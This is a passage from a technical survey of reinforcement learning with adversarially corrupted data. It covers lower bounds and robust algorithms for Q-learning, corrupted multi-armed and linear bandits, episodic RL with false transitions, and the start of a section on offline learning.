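The two-world argument for averages carries over to an MDP with one state and one action, where Q* = R/(1−γ). In world A, the genuine reward is always 0 and the adversary inserts σ/√ε with probability ε, while in world B the same large rewards are genuine. The mean rewards differ by σ√ε, so the two values of Q* differ by

σ√ε/(1−γ).

With σ = 1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, Q* is 0 in world A and 1 in world B. The learner's estimate is therefore off by 0.5 or more with probability at least one half in at least one world.

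The published proof uses a symmetric pair of processes. In process 1, the genuine reward is σ/√ε with probability ε/(4(1−ε)) and 0 otherwise. Process 2 has −σ/√ε in place of σ/√ε. The adversary then adds false rewards that make the observations identical:

| Observed reward | Process 1: genuine + false | Process 2: genuine + false | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −σ/√ε | 0 + ε/2 | ε/4 + ε/4 | ε/2 |
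| 0 | (1 − 5ε/4) + ε/4 | (1 − 5ε/4) + ε/4 | 1 − ε |
| σ/√ε | ε/4 + ε/4 | 0 + ε/2 | ε/2 |

For the same numbers as before, Q* is about 0.25 in process 1 and −0.25 in process 2. The theorem guarantees an error of at least σ√ε/(8(1−γ)), or 0.125, with probability at least 1/4. This is weaker than the result for worlds A and B, partly because the two values of Q* are closer together and partly because the proof uses the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, which also covers data distributions that differ. Here the two distributions are identical, so an error of 0.25 with probability 1/2 follows directly. These differences affect only the constant.

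The lower bound holds even if the learner has a simulator that supplies a reward for every state-action pair at each iteration, can run for any number of iterations, and is given ε, σ and γ. As with estimating an average, only stronger assumptions about the genuine rewards can reduce the penalty.

The bound can also be expressed as an equivalent number of clean rewards. The mean of m clean rewards has a typical error of σ/√m, which equals σ√ε when m = 1/ε. An unlimited supply of rewards with 1% corruption is therefore roughly as useful as 100 clean rewards per state-action pair. A learner that could verify a few thousand rewards for each pair would have a smaller error if it used only those.

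An error in Q* does harm only if it leads to a worse decision, which cannot happen in these processes because they offer no choice of action. Suppose we add a second action that always gives a reward of σ√ε/2 and also returns to the same state. This action is better than the original by σ√ε/2 per step in world A, and worse by the same amount in world B. A learner that commits to one action chooses wrongly in at least one world and loses σ√ε/(2(1−γ)), or 0.5 in the example. Choosing at random can at best halve this worst-case loss. Heavy-tailed rewards therefore force a loss of the same order in the quality of the policy, although the theorem by Maity and Mitra covers only the estimation of Q*.

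### Is the penalty ε or √ε?

Summaries of this research sometimes describe the penalty as proportional to the corruption fraction ε. The abstract of the 2024 paper by Maity and Mitra and the conclusion of the 2026 paper both do this, although the penalty in both papers' main theorems scales with √ε. The O(ε) in the abstract of Maity and Mitra's TD paper is correct because it refers to the squared error.

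The lower bound shows that the penalty for heavy-tailed rewards cannot be literally proportional to ε. For example, with γ = 0.9, σ = 1 and ε = 0.0001, an error bound of 10ε would be 0.001, but the two worlds force an error of at least 0.05. This also makes cleaning the data less effective, because removing three quarters of the false rewards only halves a penalty of order √ε, whereas it would cut a penalty of order ε to a quarter.

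### Removing the factor 1/λ_min

The lower bound does not contain λ_min, and there is little reason to expect it to under Huber contamination, because rare pairs have no larger share of false rewards than frequent ones. Yet in the earlier example with 100 pairs, if the constant in Robust Async-Q's corruption term is set to 1, that term is 100, while the forced error is 0.5.

In their paper on batching, Maity and Mitra close this gap with an algorithm called BR-Async-Q. It divides the T steps into about 2·log T/(1−γ) epochs of equal length and keeps the table Q fixed during each epoch. At the end of an epoch, the learner does the following for every state-action pair:

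1. It takes the trimmed mean of the pair's rewards from that epoch and clips the result to a threshold.
2. For each visit to the pair, it looks up the largest table entry for the observed next state. It clips these values to a range that contains all table entries and averages them.
3. It adds γ times this average to the reward estimate and moves the pair's entry about halfway towards the sum.

If the learner did not visit a pair during the epoch, it uses 0 for both estimates. The epochs are long enough to make this unlikely.

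Robust Async-Q updates one entry per step, so its error shrinks at a rate that depends on the least visited pair. BR-Async-Q updates all entries together. With a step size of about 1/2, its error is multiplied by about (1+γ)/2 each epoch, or 0.95 for γ = 0.9, regardless of λ_min. If the sums in step 3 are off by at most Δ, this adds at most Δ/(1−γ) to the final error. A small λ_min reduces the number of samples per pair, which increases the part of Δ that comes from random sampling but doesn't change the part of order σ√ε.

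When only rewards are false, the resulting bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

‖Q − Q*‖∞ ≤ d₀/T + O( σ̃ · √(log T · log(NT/δ)) / ( (1−γ)^(5/2) · √(λ_min·T) ) ) + O( σ√ε/(1−γ) ).

The symbols mean the same as in the bound for Robust Async-Q. The last term matches the lower bound in ε, σ and γ.

The theorem assumes that each state is drawn independently. Maity and Mitra expect it to extend to a single trajectory by the same method of keeping only well-separated samples. The theorem also requires long runs, about 68 million steps for 100 equally frequent state-action pairs with γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01. Even then, it guarantees only about 940 rewards per pair in each epoch, while for ε = 0.01 the trimmed mean needs about 12,300 for its clipping limits to exist. Longer epochs would solve this but would increase the constant in the clean-data term.

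Maity and Mitra attribute the improvement to batching, which reduces the variance of each update. But a more careful count of the errors seems to remove the factor from Robust Async-Q as well. Each time the learner visits a pair, the update adds a reward error of at most Kσ√ε with weight α, where K is the constant of the trimmed mean, and multiplies the weights of all earlier errors by 1 − α. The weights add up to at most 1 however rare the visits are, because earlier errors shrink only when a new one is added.

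The published proof counts an error at every step, which produces the factor 1/λ_min. Counting errors only at visits would leave a corruption term of about Kσ√ε/(1−γ), plus a random fluctuation that vanishes as T grows. Maity and Mitra do not give this argument, but it implies that the original algorithm never had the larger penalty. The main benefit of batching would then be a better clean-data term, with 1/λ_min^(1/2) in place of 1/λ_min^(3/2).

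### When the adversary can choose the rare pairs

Maity and Mitra explain that rare visits do not amplify corruption under Huber's model because the adversary controls what to inject but not when. Under strong contamination, the adversary also controls the timing, so rare visits can amplify corruption. Their 2024 analysis avoids this problem because it counts corruption by whole iterations of a simulator. Every state-action pair has the same number of rewards, so an adversary that may corrupt 1% of iterations can corrupt at most 1% of any pair's rewards.

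On a trajectory, as noted earlier, a strong adversary can concentrate on the least visited pair. Maity and Mitra have no theorem for this case, but we can estimate the damage informally. The adversary can falsify a share of about ε/λ_min of that pair's rewards, so the two-world argument applies with ε/λ_min in place of ε. The unavoidable error becomes

σ√(ε/λ_min) / (2(1−γ)).

In one example, a single state has two actions, L and R, that both return to it. The learner collects data by taking L in 1% of steps and R otherwise. R always gives a reward of −1, and L has the rewards of world A or world B, so L is better in both. With ε = 0.001, the adversary can falsify 10% of the rewards for L. For σ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the forced error is about 1.6, compared with 0.16 under Huber contamination.

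The penalty is thus larger by a factor of 1/√λ_min, which is 10 here. A trimmed mean that allows for a corrupted share of ε/λ_min would match this order if that share is below about 1/16. Once ε exceeds λ_min/2, no estimator can give a guarantee.

### False next states

BR-Async-Q also allows next states to be false with a separate probability η, which adds a term of order σ̃η/(1−γ)² to the error bound. This term is proportional to η because the value of a next state has a limited range. If the learner used the same trimmed mean for these values as for rewards, the bound would contain √η.

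Maity and Mitra prove no lower bound for false next states, but another pair of worlds shows that the term has the right order when the data come from a simulator. Suppose a "high" state gives a reward of 1 per step and a "low" state gives −1 forever. In one world, the high state always returns to itself, but with probability η the adversary reports a move to the low state. In the other world, these moves are real. The data are identical, and the values of the high state differ by

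2γη / ( (1−γ)(1−γ+γη) ).

This is of order η/(1−γ)² when η is smaller than 1−γ. For γ = 0.9 and η = 0.01, the values are 10 and 8.35, so the learner must be off by at least 0.8 in one of the worlds.

Under the model as stated, the learner can avoid this penalty on a single trajectory. The adversary falsifies the report of the next state, but the learner always observes its current state correctly, so one step later it sees where it really went and can discard the false report. The problem remains when states are drawn independently, as in the theorem, or if the adversary could also falsify the current state.

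### A constant of about 100

The remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds is in the numerical constants. According to Maity and Mitra, a constant of 20√3, or about 35, suffices for the estimator of Lugosi and Mendelson, and about 100 suffices after the adjustment for Huber contamination. The table below compares the corruption terms for σ = 1, ε = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and λ_min = 0.01. The lower bound comes from worlds A and B.

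| | Lower bound | BR-Async-Q | Robust Async-Q (published) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption fraction | √ε | √ε | √ε |
| Reward noise | σ | σ | σ |
| Effective length of the future | 1/(1−γ) | 1/(1−γ) | 1/(1−γ) |
| Least visited pair | no factor | no factor | 1/λ_min |
| Constant | 1/2 | about 100 | about 100 |
| Value in the example | 0.5 | 100 | 10,000 |

If no mean reward exceeds 1 in absolute value, a table of zeros is never off by more than 10, which is a better guarantee than either algorithm has. The corruption term of BR-Async-Q falls below 10 only when ε is below 1 in 10,000, and the published term of Robust Async-Q only when ε is below 1 in 100 million.

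These numbers depend more on the proofs than on how the algorithms perform. In worlds A and B, the trimmed mean returns 0 once the sample is large enough, so the error in Q* is at most 1. The theorem also uses one constant for both parts of the estimator's error. With unlimited data, its explicit version bounds the corruption part by about 35σ√ε instead of 100σ√ε.

### Which clean-data rate do the algorithms match?

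Maity and Mitra state on their conference slides that the shrinking term of Robust Async-Q matches known rates for vanilla Q-learning, citing Wainwright, Qu and Wierman, and Li and colleagues. The rates all depend on T as 1/√T, but not all of their other factors match.

Wainwright's bound for synchronous data and Qu and Wierman's bound for a trajectory have the same power of 1/(1−γ) as the robust bound. Qu and Wierman's bound has a smaller factor for rare visits than the robust bound, which Maity and Mitra report as 1/λ_min. Li, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Is Q-learning minimax optimal?*, improved both factors, to 1/(1−γ)² and 1/√λ_min, for rewards between 0 and 1.

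The next table gives the factor in front of 1/√T for λ_min = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, omitting constants, logarithms and the mixing time.

| Bound | Corrupted rewards? | Factor | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and Wierman | no | 1/(λ_min(1−γ)^(5/2)) | 32,000 |
| Li and colleagues | no | 1/(λ_min^(1/2)(1−γ)²) | 1,000 |
| Robust Async-Q | yes | 1/(λ_min^(3/2)(1−γ)^(5/2)) | 316,000 |
| BR-Async-Q | yes | 1/(λ_min^(1/2)(1−γ)^(5/2)) | 3,200 |

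The amount of data needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of this factor. By these bounds, Robust Async-Q needs 100 times as much data as Qu and Wierman's result requires for vanilla Q-learning, and 100,000 times as much as Li and colleagues' result requires. BR-Async-Q needs less data than Qu and Wierman's result requires, and only ten times as much as Li and colleagues' does. This factor of ten is 1/(1−γ), so it grows as future rewards are given more weight.

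Slow mixing widens the difference. In the trajectory version of the robust bound, the 1/√T term scales with the square root of the mixing time, while in the bound of Li and colleagues, the mixing time affects only how long the learner must run before the guarantee applies.

None of this shows that robustness requires a slower rate. When only rewards are false, a learner could estimate the mean rewards with trimmed means, estimate the transition probabilities from the genuine transitions, and solve the Bellman equation for the estimated process. The reward errors would add at most order

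( σ/(1−γ) ) · ( √ε + 1/√n )

for n visits per pair, ignoring logarithms. For clean data with known rewards, theorists have already shown that this model-based approach has an error of order 1/((1−γ)^(3/2)·√n) when n is large. No method can improve on that order, and vanilla Q-learning does not reach it. By the triangle inequality, the combined method would have the best known clean-data rate and a corruption term of the right order. Its drawback is memory, since it has to store estimated transition probabilities for every pair as well as the table. Maity and Mitra do not analyse such a method. They study Q-learning, which updates its values without building a model.

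### When more data stops helping

The additive term takes over when it equals the term that shrinks with T. For Robust Async-Q, with σ̃ = σ and without constants and logarithms, this happens when

1/( λ_min^(3/2) · (1−γ)^(5/2) · √T ) = √ε/( λ_min(1−γ) ),

which gives

T = 1/( λ_min · (1−γ)³ · ε ).

For λ_min = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the crossover is at 10 million steps. BR-Async-Q has the same crossover, because both terms of its bound are smaller by the same factor, 1/λ_min. The synchronous algorithm reaches it after 100,000 iterations, which is also 10 million samples if there are 100 state-action pairs. At the crossover, the error bound is about 200 for Robust Async-Q and about 2 for BR-Async-Q.

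Including the logarithms, with N = 100 and δ = 0.01, raises the crossover substantially, to about 7 billion steps for BR-Async-Q and 240 billion for Robust Async-Q. The constant of about 100 matters less because it multiplies both the noise and the corruption term in the proofs and largely cancels.

The crossover depends on the method as well as the problem, because a more efficient learner reaches the unavoidable error sooner. A trimmed mean of the rewards approaches its limit after about 1/ε visits to a pair, or 100 in the example. The least visited pair gets 100 visits in about 10,000 steps. The other factor of 1,000 in the formula, 1/(1−γ)³, comes from the bound on the noise in Q-learning. With the model-based method, the crossover would be at 1/(λ_min(1−γ)ε), or 100,000 steps.

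Beyond the crossover, cleaner data lower the bound more than additional data do. At 100 million steps, the simplified bound for BR-Async-Q is 1.32. Ten times as many steps would lower it to 1.10, while removing three quarters of the false rewards would lower it to 0.82.

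## Is the penalty also additive when the learner explores and pays for its mistakes?

The guarantees for Q-learning concern only the accuracy of the final table, so they ignore bad decisions during data collection. In online learning, every decision counts because regret is the total reward that the learner loses over all T rounds compared with the best policy. False data can also do more lasting harm here, because they can lead the learner to stop trying the best action, and it then never collects the data that would correct the mistake.

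The penalty can still be additive. For several online problems, researchers have proved regret bounds of order √T + C, where C is the corruption budget. The first bounds multiplied √T by C. This product is hardest to avoid when the adversary can change transitions as well as rewards.

### From a corruption budget to a corrupted share

A regret bound of √T + C means an average loss of at most 1/√T + C/T per round, so the penalty per round is proportional to the average corruption. With a million rounds and C = 10,000, the average loss is at most about 0.011, of which corruption accounts for 0.01.

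This linear penalty agrees with the √ε penalty that Maity and Mitra prove for heavy-tailed rewards once we convert ε into a budget. In the two-world argument, the adversary inserts a reward of σ/√ε with probability ε, so the average change per round, C/T, is about ε · σ/√ε = σ√ε. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, both penalties are of order 0.1. If all rewards, including false ones, lie between 0 and 1, each false reward uses at most 1 of the budget, so C/T is at most about ε and the penalty is linear in ε too.

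Still, a budget limits the total size of the changes, while ε limits only their number, so neither kind of guarantee implies the other. In a million rounds, one false reward of a million raises C/T to 1, which makes a budget bound useless but would barely change a trimmed mean. Papers on the online setting usually assume that rewards lie in a fixed range or have tails light enough for the learner to clip outliers.

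When an adversary corrupts each round with probability η, regret over T rounds must grow at least in proportion to ηT, as Kapoor, Patel and Kar proved in *Corruption-Tolerant Bandit Learning* (2019). For example, suppose there are two actions, and each appears to give a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The adversary leaves the first action's rewards alone but replaces a share η = 0.01 of the second's, either always with 1 or always with 0. The second action's true mean is then about 0.495 or 0.505, but the learner sees the same data in both cases. It therefore chooses the second action equally often in both, and in at least one of them it loses about 0.0025 or more per round, which adds up to a regret of at least about 2,500 over a million rounds.

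Heavy tails make the unavoidable loss larger. In the earlier choice between a fixed reward and the rewards of world A or world B, the learner loses at least σ√ε/4 per round in one of the worlds. For σ = 1 and ε = 0.01 this is 0.025, ten times the loss with bounded rewards. *Bandits Corrupted by Nature* (Basu, 2022) studies heavy-tailed rewards mixed with false rewards of any size, chosen by an adversary that ignores the learner's history. Its lower bounds indicate that this problem is harder than learning from clean heavy-tailed rewards, and an algorithm based on Huber's robust mean nearly attains them.

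Other methods similarly replace the average. According to *What You See May Not Be What You Get* (2019), Kapoor and colleagues use the median for normally distributed rewards and need the false rewards to be bounded. That paper's own method allows unbounded false rewards and averages the samples in a short interval that contains most of them.

### How an attacker gets the best arm eliminated

The simplest online problem is the multi-armed bandit, an MDP with one state and K actions, called arms. Let Δ be the gap between the best arm's mean reward and another arm's. On clean data, good algorithms have regret of order (log T)/Δ for each inferior arm, or total regret of order √(KT) for the worst-case gaps.

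Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) introduced the budget model for this problem in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*. In each round, the adversary sees every arm's genuine reward and the probability that the learner will choose it, but not which arm the learner will draw. It may then change any reward to another value between 0 and 1. The corruption in a round is the largest change to any arm's reward, and C is the sum over all rounds. Changes to arms that the learner doesn't choose also count, so the adversary can use up budget without affecting the learner.

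The starting point is active arm elimination. The learner pulls all remaining arms in turn and gives each average a margin of error of order √(log T/n) after n pulls. It permanently drops an arm when its average falls below another's by more than the sum of their margins. This saves pulls on clean data, but it relies on a short initial phase. For T = 1,000,000 and two arms, suppose the adversary reports 0 for the better arm and 1 for the worse one. With margins of exactly √(log T/n), the learner drops the better arm after 56 pulls of each. The adversary has changed the rewards by a total of at most 112, and the learner chooses the worse arm for the remaining 999,888 rounds. If the true gap is 0.5, the learner loses about half a million in reward.

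A learner that knows C can widen the margin to

√(log T/n) + C/n,

because a budget of C cannot shift an average of n rewards by more than C/n. The learner drops an inferior arm once both parts of the margin are small compared with Δ, which takes about log T/Δ² + C/Δ pulls. Each pull costs Δ, so the regret from that arm is of order

log T/Δ + C.

The penalty was thus already additive in 2018 for known C. (The paper's Theorem 1 has C/Δ, but Lykouris and colleagues remark later that the gap Δ can be left out.) Summed over all arms, the corruption term is KC. But a learner prepared for a budget of C incurs this term even when nobody attacks.

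### From a product to a sum

To avoid this, Lykouris and colleagues run about log T copies of the elimination algorithm in parallel. In each round, the learner uses copy ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). A copy that runs about once in C rounds is exposed to only a constant amount of corruption on average, so it can use nearly ordinary margins. When this copy drops an arm, all copies that run more often must drop it too.

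The slow copy makes reliable decisions, but the learner waits a long time for them. It needs about log T/Δ² pulls of an inferior arm, and between two of its turns, C rounds pass in which misled faster copies may choose that arm every time. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting regret is at most of order

Σ [ ( KC·log(KT/δ) + log T ) / Δ ] · log(KT/δ),

where the sum runs over all inferior arms. C now multiplies 1/Δ, the main factor in the clean-data regret.

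*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) separated the two. Its algorithm, BARBAR, never permanently drops an arm. It runs in epochs whose minimum length quadruples each time. For each epoch, it estimates every arm's gap using only data from the previous epoch, then plans n pulls of that arm, with n proportional to one over the squared estimate. In each round of an epoch of length N, it picks an arm at random, choosing each with probability n/N.

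Choosing arms at random limits the adversary's influence. If the adversary adds C_m of corruption in epoch m, only about C_m·n/N of it affects an arm chosen with probability n/N. Averaged over n pulls, this corruption shifts the arm's average reward by about C_m/N, however rarely the learner pulls the arm.

A rough calculation shows why the penalty is a sum. For an attack to hide an inferior arm with gap Δ, the shift C_m/N must be at least of order Δ. In the next epoch, the learner may pull that arm up to a constant times N times, at a cost of Δ each. The extra regret is then of order

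N · Δ ≤ N · C_m/N = C_m.

After another epoch of honest data, the estimate recovers. Adding over epochs and arms gives KC, and the full bound is of order

KC + Σ (log T/Δ) · log( (K/δ)·log T ).

Gupta and colleagues measure regret with the true mean rewards, while Lykouris and colleagues use the rewards after corruption. Both papers define C the same way.

With ten arms, nine of which have a gap of 0.1, Σ 1/Δ is 90. For C = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, the multiplicative bound is about 10 · 100 · 90 = 90,000, while the additive bound is about 1,000 + 90 = 1,090. A learner that never chose the best arm would lose 100,000 over a million rounds, so the multiplicative bound guarantees almost nothing over that many rounds. However, BARBAR's constants are large. With δ = 0.01, it spends its first epoch, about 123,000 rounds, choosing uniformly among the ten arms.

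Longer epochs remove the factor K. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) points out that BARBAR's epoch length depends on the observed rewards, so the adversary can influence it. Its new algorithm, BARBAT, fixes the length in advance at about K times the largest number of pulls planned for any one arm, and gives the spare rounds to the arm that did best in the previous epoch. For the same planned pulls, an attack now shifts each average by only 1/K as much, and the corruption term falls from KC to C. The change also adds a term of order K·log²(1/Δ)/Δ, which doesn't grow with T.

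No algorithm can do better than order C when regret counts true rewards. Lykouris and colleagues consider two arms with a gap of 1 whose rewards the adversary makes identical for the first C rounds, so the learner can only guess which arm is better and loses C/2 on average. A 2019 bound by Julian Zimmert and Yevgeny Seldin has a corruption term of √(C·Σ 1/Δ), which can be much smaller than C. The two results are compatible because Zimmert and Seldin count rewards after corruption, which makes the two arms equally good during those C rounds.

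### An adversary who sees the chosen arm

BARBAR's protection fails if the adversary can see which arm the learner chose before corrupting the reward. The adversary can then save its budget for rounds where the learner pulls the arm it wants to discredit, and shift that arm's average by C_m/n instead of C_m/N.

When the adversary acts after seeing the learner's choice, the factor K is unavoidable. Suppose one of K arms always gives a reward of 1 and the others always give 0. The adversary reports 0 the first C times the learner pulls the good arm, so until then all arms look the same. The learner has to pull an arm more than C times to rule it out, and on average it goes through about half the arms before it finds the good one. It therefore loses about KC/2 in reward. An adversary that had to act before the learner's choice would have to falsify the good arm's reward in every round, and would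 use up its budget after C rounds.

*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024) studies this stronger adversary. When the learner doesn't know C, the paper's regret bounds are √(KT) + KC² and KC√T. The penalty is additive but quadratic in C in the first bound, and multiplicative in the second.

### Why false transitions are harder than false rewards

If we only want a bound of order √T, there is a shortcut for bandits. Some algorithms, such as EXP3, have a regret of order √(KT) for any sequence of rewards, even one that an adversary chooses entirely, provided that the adversary doesn't see the current choice. Such an algorithm does almost as well on the corrupted rewards as the best arm does. Replacing corrupted by genuine rewards changes the total of the best arm by at most C, and the learner's total by at most C. The regret in genuine rewards is therefore at most of order

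√(KT) + 2C,

and the learner doesn't need to know C. The harder achievement of the bandit papers is to keep the smaller clean-data regret of order log T/Δ.

The shortcut extends to episodic MDPs with false rewards and genuine transitions, because algorithms with regret of order √T exist there for arbitrary rewards. It fails when the adversary also controls transitions. As *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* recounts, researchers first showed that keeping regret below order T against arbitrary transitions is computationally hard, and later that the learner's observations don't contain enough information to do so. Any useful guarantee must therefore, from the start, depend on the amount of corruption.

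In these models, a corrupted transition actually moves the learner to a state that the adversary's process selects, and the episode continues from there. Regret still measures how well the learner's policy would do in the nominal MDP. In Maity and Mitra's batching paper, by contrast, only the report of the next state is false.

### The first bounds for episodic learning

Thodoris Lykouris, Max Simchowitz and colleagues gave the first guarantee of this kind in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*. They define C as the number of corrupted episodes. The rewards and transitions in a corrupted episode can be arbitrary, and a slightly changed episode counts as much as a completely changed one.

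Two standard approaches fail here. A few false episodes at the start can easily mislead optimistic algorithms, which choose the action with the highest plausible value. Elimination algorithms choose at random among the actions they haven't yet ruled out, and their regret can grow exponentially with the episode length H. If the learner must choose the right one of two actions at each of 20 steps to get any reward, random choices succeed about once in a million episodes.

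The algorithm of Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues combines the two approaches. It runs several learners with different tolerance for corruption, as in the bandit method, and each chooses optimistically among the actions that it still considers plausible. The learners cannot simply alternate, because one learner's choices determine which states another will see, so the algorithm needs a special schedule within episodes. Each learner also combines its own estimates with estimates from all the data. With S states, A actions and T steps in total, the regret is at most

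(C+1) · Õ( min{ √(SAT), G } + SA(C+S) ) · poly(H).

G measures how hard it is to tell good actions from bad ones, and poly(H) is a power of the episode length. In the worst case this is C√T + C², leaving out the other factors.

Chen, Du and Jamieson obtained the first additive bound in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. They treat every policy as an arm and apply the idea of BARBAR. A subroutine estimates the values of all policies in a set Π from shared data, because there are too many policies to try one at a time. Ten states, two actions and ten steps already allow 2^100 policies. The subroutine needs about log|Π|/u² episodes to reach accuracy u, and the natural logarithm of 2^100 is only about 69.

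They also measure the size of the corruption and keep two budgets. For each episode, C^r adds up the largest change in mean reward at each step, and C^p the largest change in the distribution of the next state. The regret is of order

min{ √T, G′ } + (1 + C^p)(C^p + C^r),

where G′ is a measure of the gaps between policies and T now counts episodes. If only rewards are false, C^p = 0 and the penalty is just C^r. With false transitions, it can be quadratic. The subroutine may then fail to finish in time, and the learner has to repeat the epoch; the factor 1 + C^p seems to come from these repetitions. Against an adversary who sees the learner's actions, a second algorithm has a penalty of (C^p + C^r)².

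A learner that knows C can avoid the square. Suppose it adds a bonus of order C/n to the estimated value of a state-action pair after n visits, to allow for the possible effect of corruption. Over N visits, these bonuses add up to

C · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N),

or about C·log N. The total over all pairs is therefore of order SAC, apart from a logarithm, and it doesn't multiply √T. Wei and colleagues give a bound of order √(SAT) + S²A + SAC for an optimistic algorithm of this type, again without powers of H and logarithms. They credit Wu and colleagues (2021) with the first algorithm for known C whose regret depends optimally on C, and with the matching lower bound. Their own method reaches √T + C without knowing C.

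The table below compares the bounds for a million episodes, keeping only the factors C and T. In the second row, all corruption is in the transitions.

| Bound | C = 10 | C = 100 | C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1+C)√T + C² (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues) | 11,100 | 111,000 | 2,001,000 |
| √T + (1+C)C (Chen and colleagues) | 1,110 | 11,100 | 1,002,000 |
| √T + C (known C) | 1,010 | 1,100 | 2,000 |

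If the reward per episode is at most 1, regret over a million episodes can't exceed a million. The first two bounds are therefore useless once C reaches 1,000, or 0.1% of the episodes, while the third is only double its value on clean data. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because a budget of 100 can mean 100 corrupted episodes or many more slightly altered ones.

### Giving uncertain samples less weight

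When the learner uses features instead of a table, it no longer has a separate average for each action, so one false reward can affect its estimates for many other actions. Wei and colleagues show that standard algorithms for linear models can then have regret of order √(CT) when only C rounds are corrupted. For T = 1,000,000 and C = 1,000, this is about 32,000, compared with 2,000 for √T + C. One of their algorithms achieves the additive bound in linear MDPs, but it is computationally inefficient. Their efficient algorithm has regret of order √((1+C)T).

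Jiafan He and colleagues solved the problem for linear contextual bandits in 2022 by giving less weight to samples about which the learner is uncertain. In round t, the learner chooses an action with a feature vector φ_t of d numbers, and the mean reward is ⟨φ_t, θ*⟩ for an unknown θ*. It estimates θ* by weighted least squares. Let

M_t = I + Σ w_s φ_s φ_sᵀ,

where the sum runs over all earlier rounds and w_s is the weight of round s. The uncertainty of the new action is U_t = √(φ_tᵀ M_t⁻¹ φ_t). It is large if the learner has little data in the direction of φ_t. The weight is

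w_t = min{ 1, α/U_t },

with a constant α that the learner sets in advance.

Suppose α = 0.05 and the action points in a direction in which M_t equals 4. Then U_t = 1/√4 = 0.5, and the sample gets a weight of 0.1. Once M_t has grown to 400 in that direction, U_t is 0.05 and new samples get a weight of 1. Without this weighting, false rewards would have the most influence early on, when there is little other data to offset them.

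The proof takes only a few steps if we ignore constants and logarithms. Let c_s be the size of the corruption in round s. The error in the estimated reward of an action is at most β times its uncertainty, where

β = √d + Σ w_s U_s c_s.

The first part comes from ordinary noise. The weights keep w_s U_s at or below α, so the second part is at most αC. Setting α = √d/C makes β at most 2√d, twice the bound for clean data.

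An optimistic learner loses at most about βU_t in round t, so it remains to add up the uncertainties. A standard result for least squares bounds Σ w_t U_t² by d, up to a logarithm. The rounds with full weight and those with reduced weight then contribute separately:

- Where w_t = 1, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives Σ U_t ≤ √(dT). Multiplied by β, this is of order d√T.
- Where w_t < 1, we have w_t U_t = α and therefore U_t = w_t U_t²/α. These uncertainties add up to at most d/α = √d·C. Multiplied by β, this is of order dC.

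The regret is therefore of order d√T + dC. Corruption no longer affects β, which multiplies √T, and contributes only through the rounds with reduced weight. Without weights, β would contain Σ U_s c_s, which can be as large as √(dC) if no c_s exceeds 1. Multiplying this by √(dT) gives d√(CT), the product that appears in the regret of standard algorithms.

For linear bandits, the weights add little computation, since the learner needs M_t anyway. The learner must know C, or an upper bound on it, to choose α. Ye, Xiong, Gu and colleagues later extended the method to nonlinear models and to MDPs, where the penalty is also additive.

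### A matching lower bound for false transitions

The weighted methods described so far estimate rewards or values by regression. In *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, Ye, He and colleagues (2024) apply weighting to a learner that estimates the transition probabilities. They assume that the learner knows the rewards, which add up to at most 1 per episode, and that the adversary corrupts only the transitions. The adversary sees the current state and action before corrupting the transition.

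The learner starts with a set 𝓜 of candidate models, one of which is correct. It scores each model by summing the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the observed transitions, dividing each term by max{1, U/α} so that uncertain transitions count less. U now depends on how much the plausible models disagree about the next state, compared with their disagreement on past data. The learner keeps all models whose score is close to the best and acts according to the one that predicts the highest reward.

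With T episodes of length H, the regret is at most of order

H · log B · √( T · log|𝓜| · D ) + C·H·D,

up to logarithms. B is a limit on the ratio between the true transition probabilities and those of any candidate. D, the eluder dimension, measures how many observations can still surprise a learner that has fitted all earlier ones. For linear MDPs with d features, D is of order d, so the corruption term is dCH.

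Ye and colleagues also prove that every algorithm must have an expected regret of at least

(H−2)(d−1)C/64

in some linear MDP, provided that T is at least of order dCH + H². This holds even if the learner knows C. The two results therefore agree in d, C and H, but not in their constants. For d = H = 10 and C = 100, the lower bound is about 113, while dCH is 10,000 before any constants.

The factors d and H depend partly on how the paper counts corruption. C limits the corruption at each of the H steps separately, so the adversary's total over all steps can be as large as HC. Corruption counts only on transitions the learner encounters, and the adversary acts after seeing the action. The bandit example with the hidden good arm suggests why such an adversary can force the learner to incur extra regret in each of d directions.

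A single corruption is also measured strictly, by the largest relative change in the probability of any possible next state. Raising a probability from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as 9, although it affects fewer than one transition in a hundred. The adversary can't send the learner to a state that is impossible under the true transitions. A budget of 100 therefore permits much less interference here than in the work of Chen and colleagues, who add up absolute changes in probability.

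The algorithm has to search through all candidate models in every episode, which takes on the order of |𝓜|TH operations. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that this is impractical for complicated model classes. They suggest training several models from different random starting points and using the variance of their predictions in place of U, but leave a practical algorithm to future work.

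## What happens with fixed datasets, human preferences and policy gradients?

Unlike a learner that explores, an offline learner must choose a policy from a fixed dataset, such as hospital records or driving logs, and cannot collect more data about an action whose rewards look doubtful. The penalty for corruption is still additive, but it grows with the number of features that describe the environment. It is of order ε when the data cover every feature well. Under weaker coverage, and for policy gradient methods, the proven upper bounds on the penalty are of order √ε or ε^(1/4), while the lower bounds remain of order ε.

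### Why the penalty grows with the dimension

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study a dataset of N tuples (s, a, r, s′) of state, action, reward and next state. Under strong contamination, an adversary inspects the whole dataset and replaces any εN tuples with ones of its choice. Episodes last H steps, and the mean reward at each step is between 0 and 1. The environment is a linear MDP, meaning that every state-action pair has a known feature vector of d numbers, and the mean reward and transition probabilities are linear functions of that vector. A tabular MDP is the special case in which each pair has its own feature, so d is the number of pairs.

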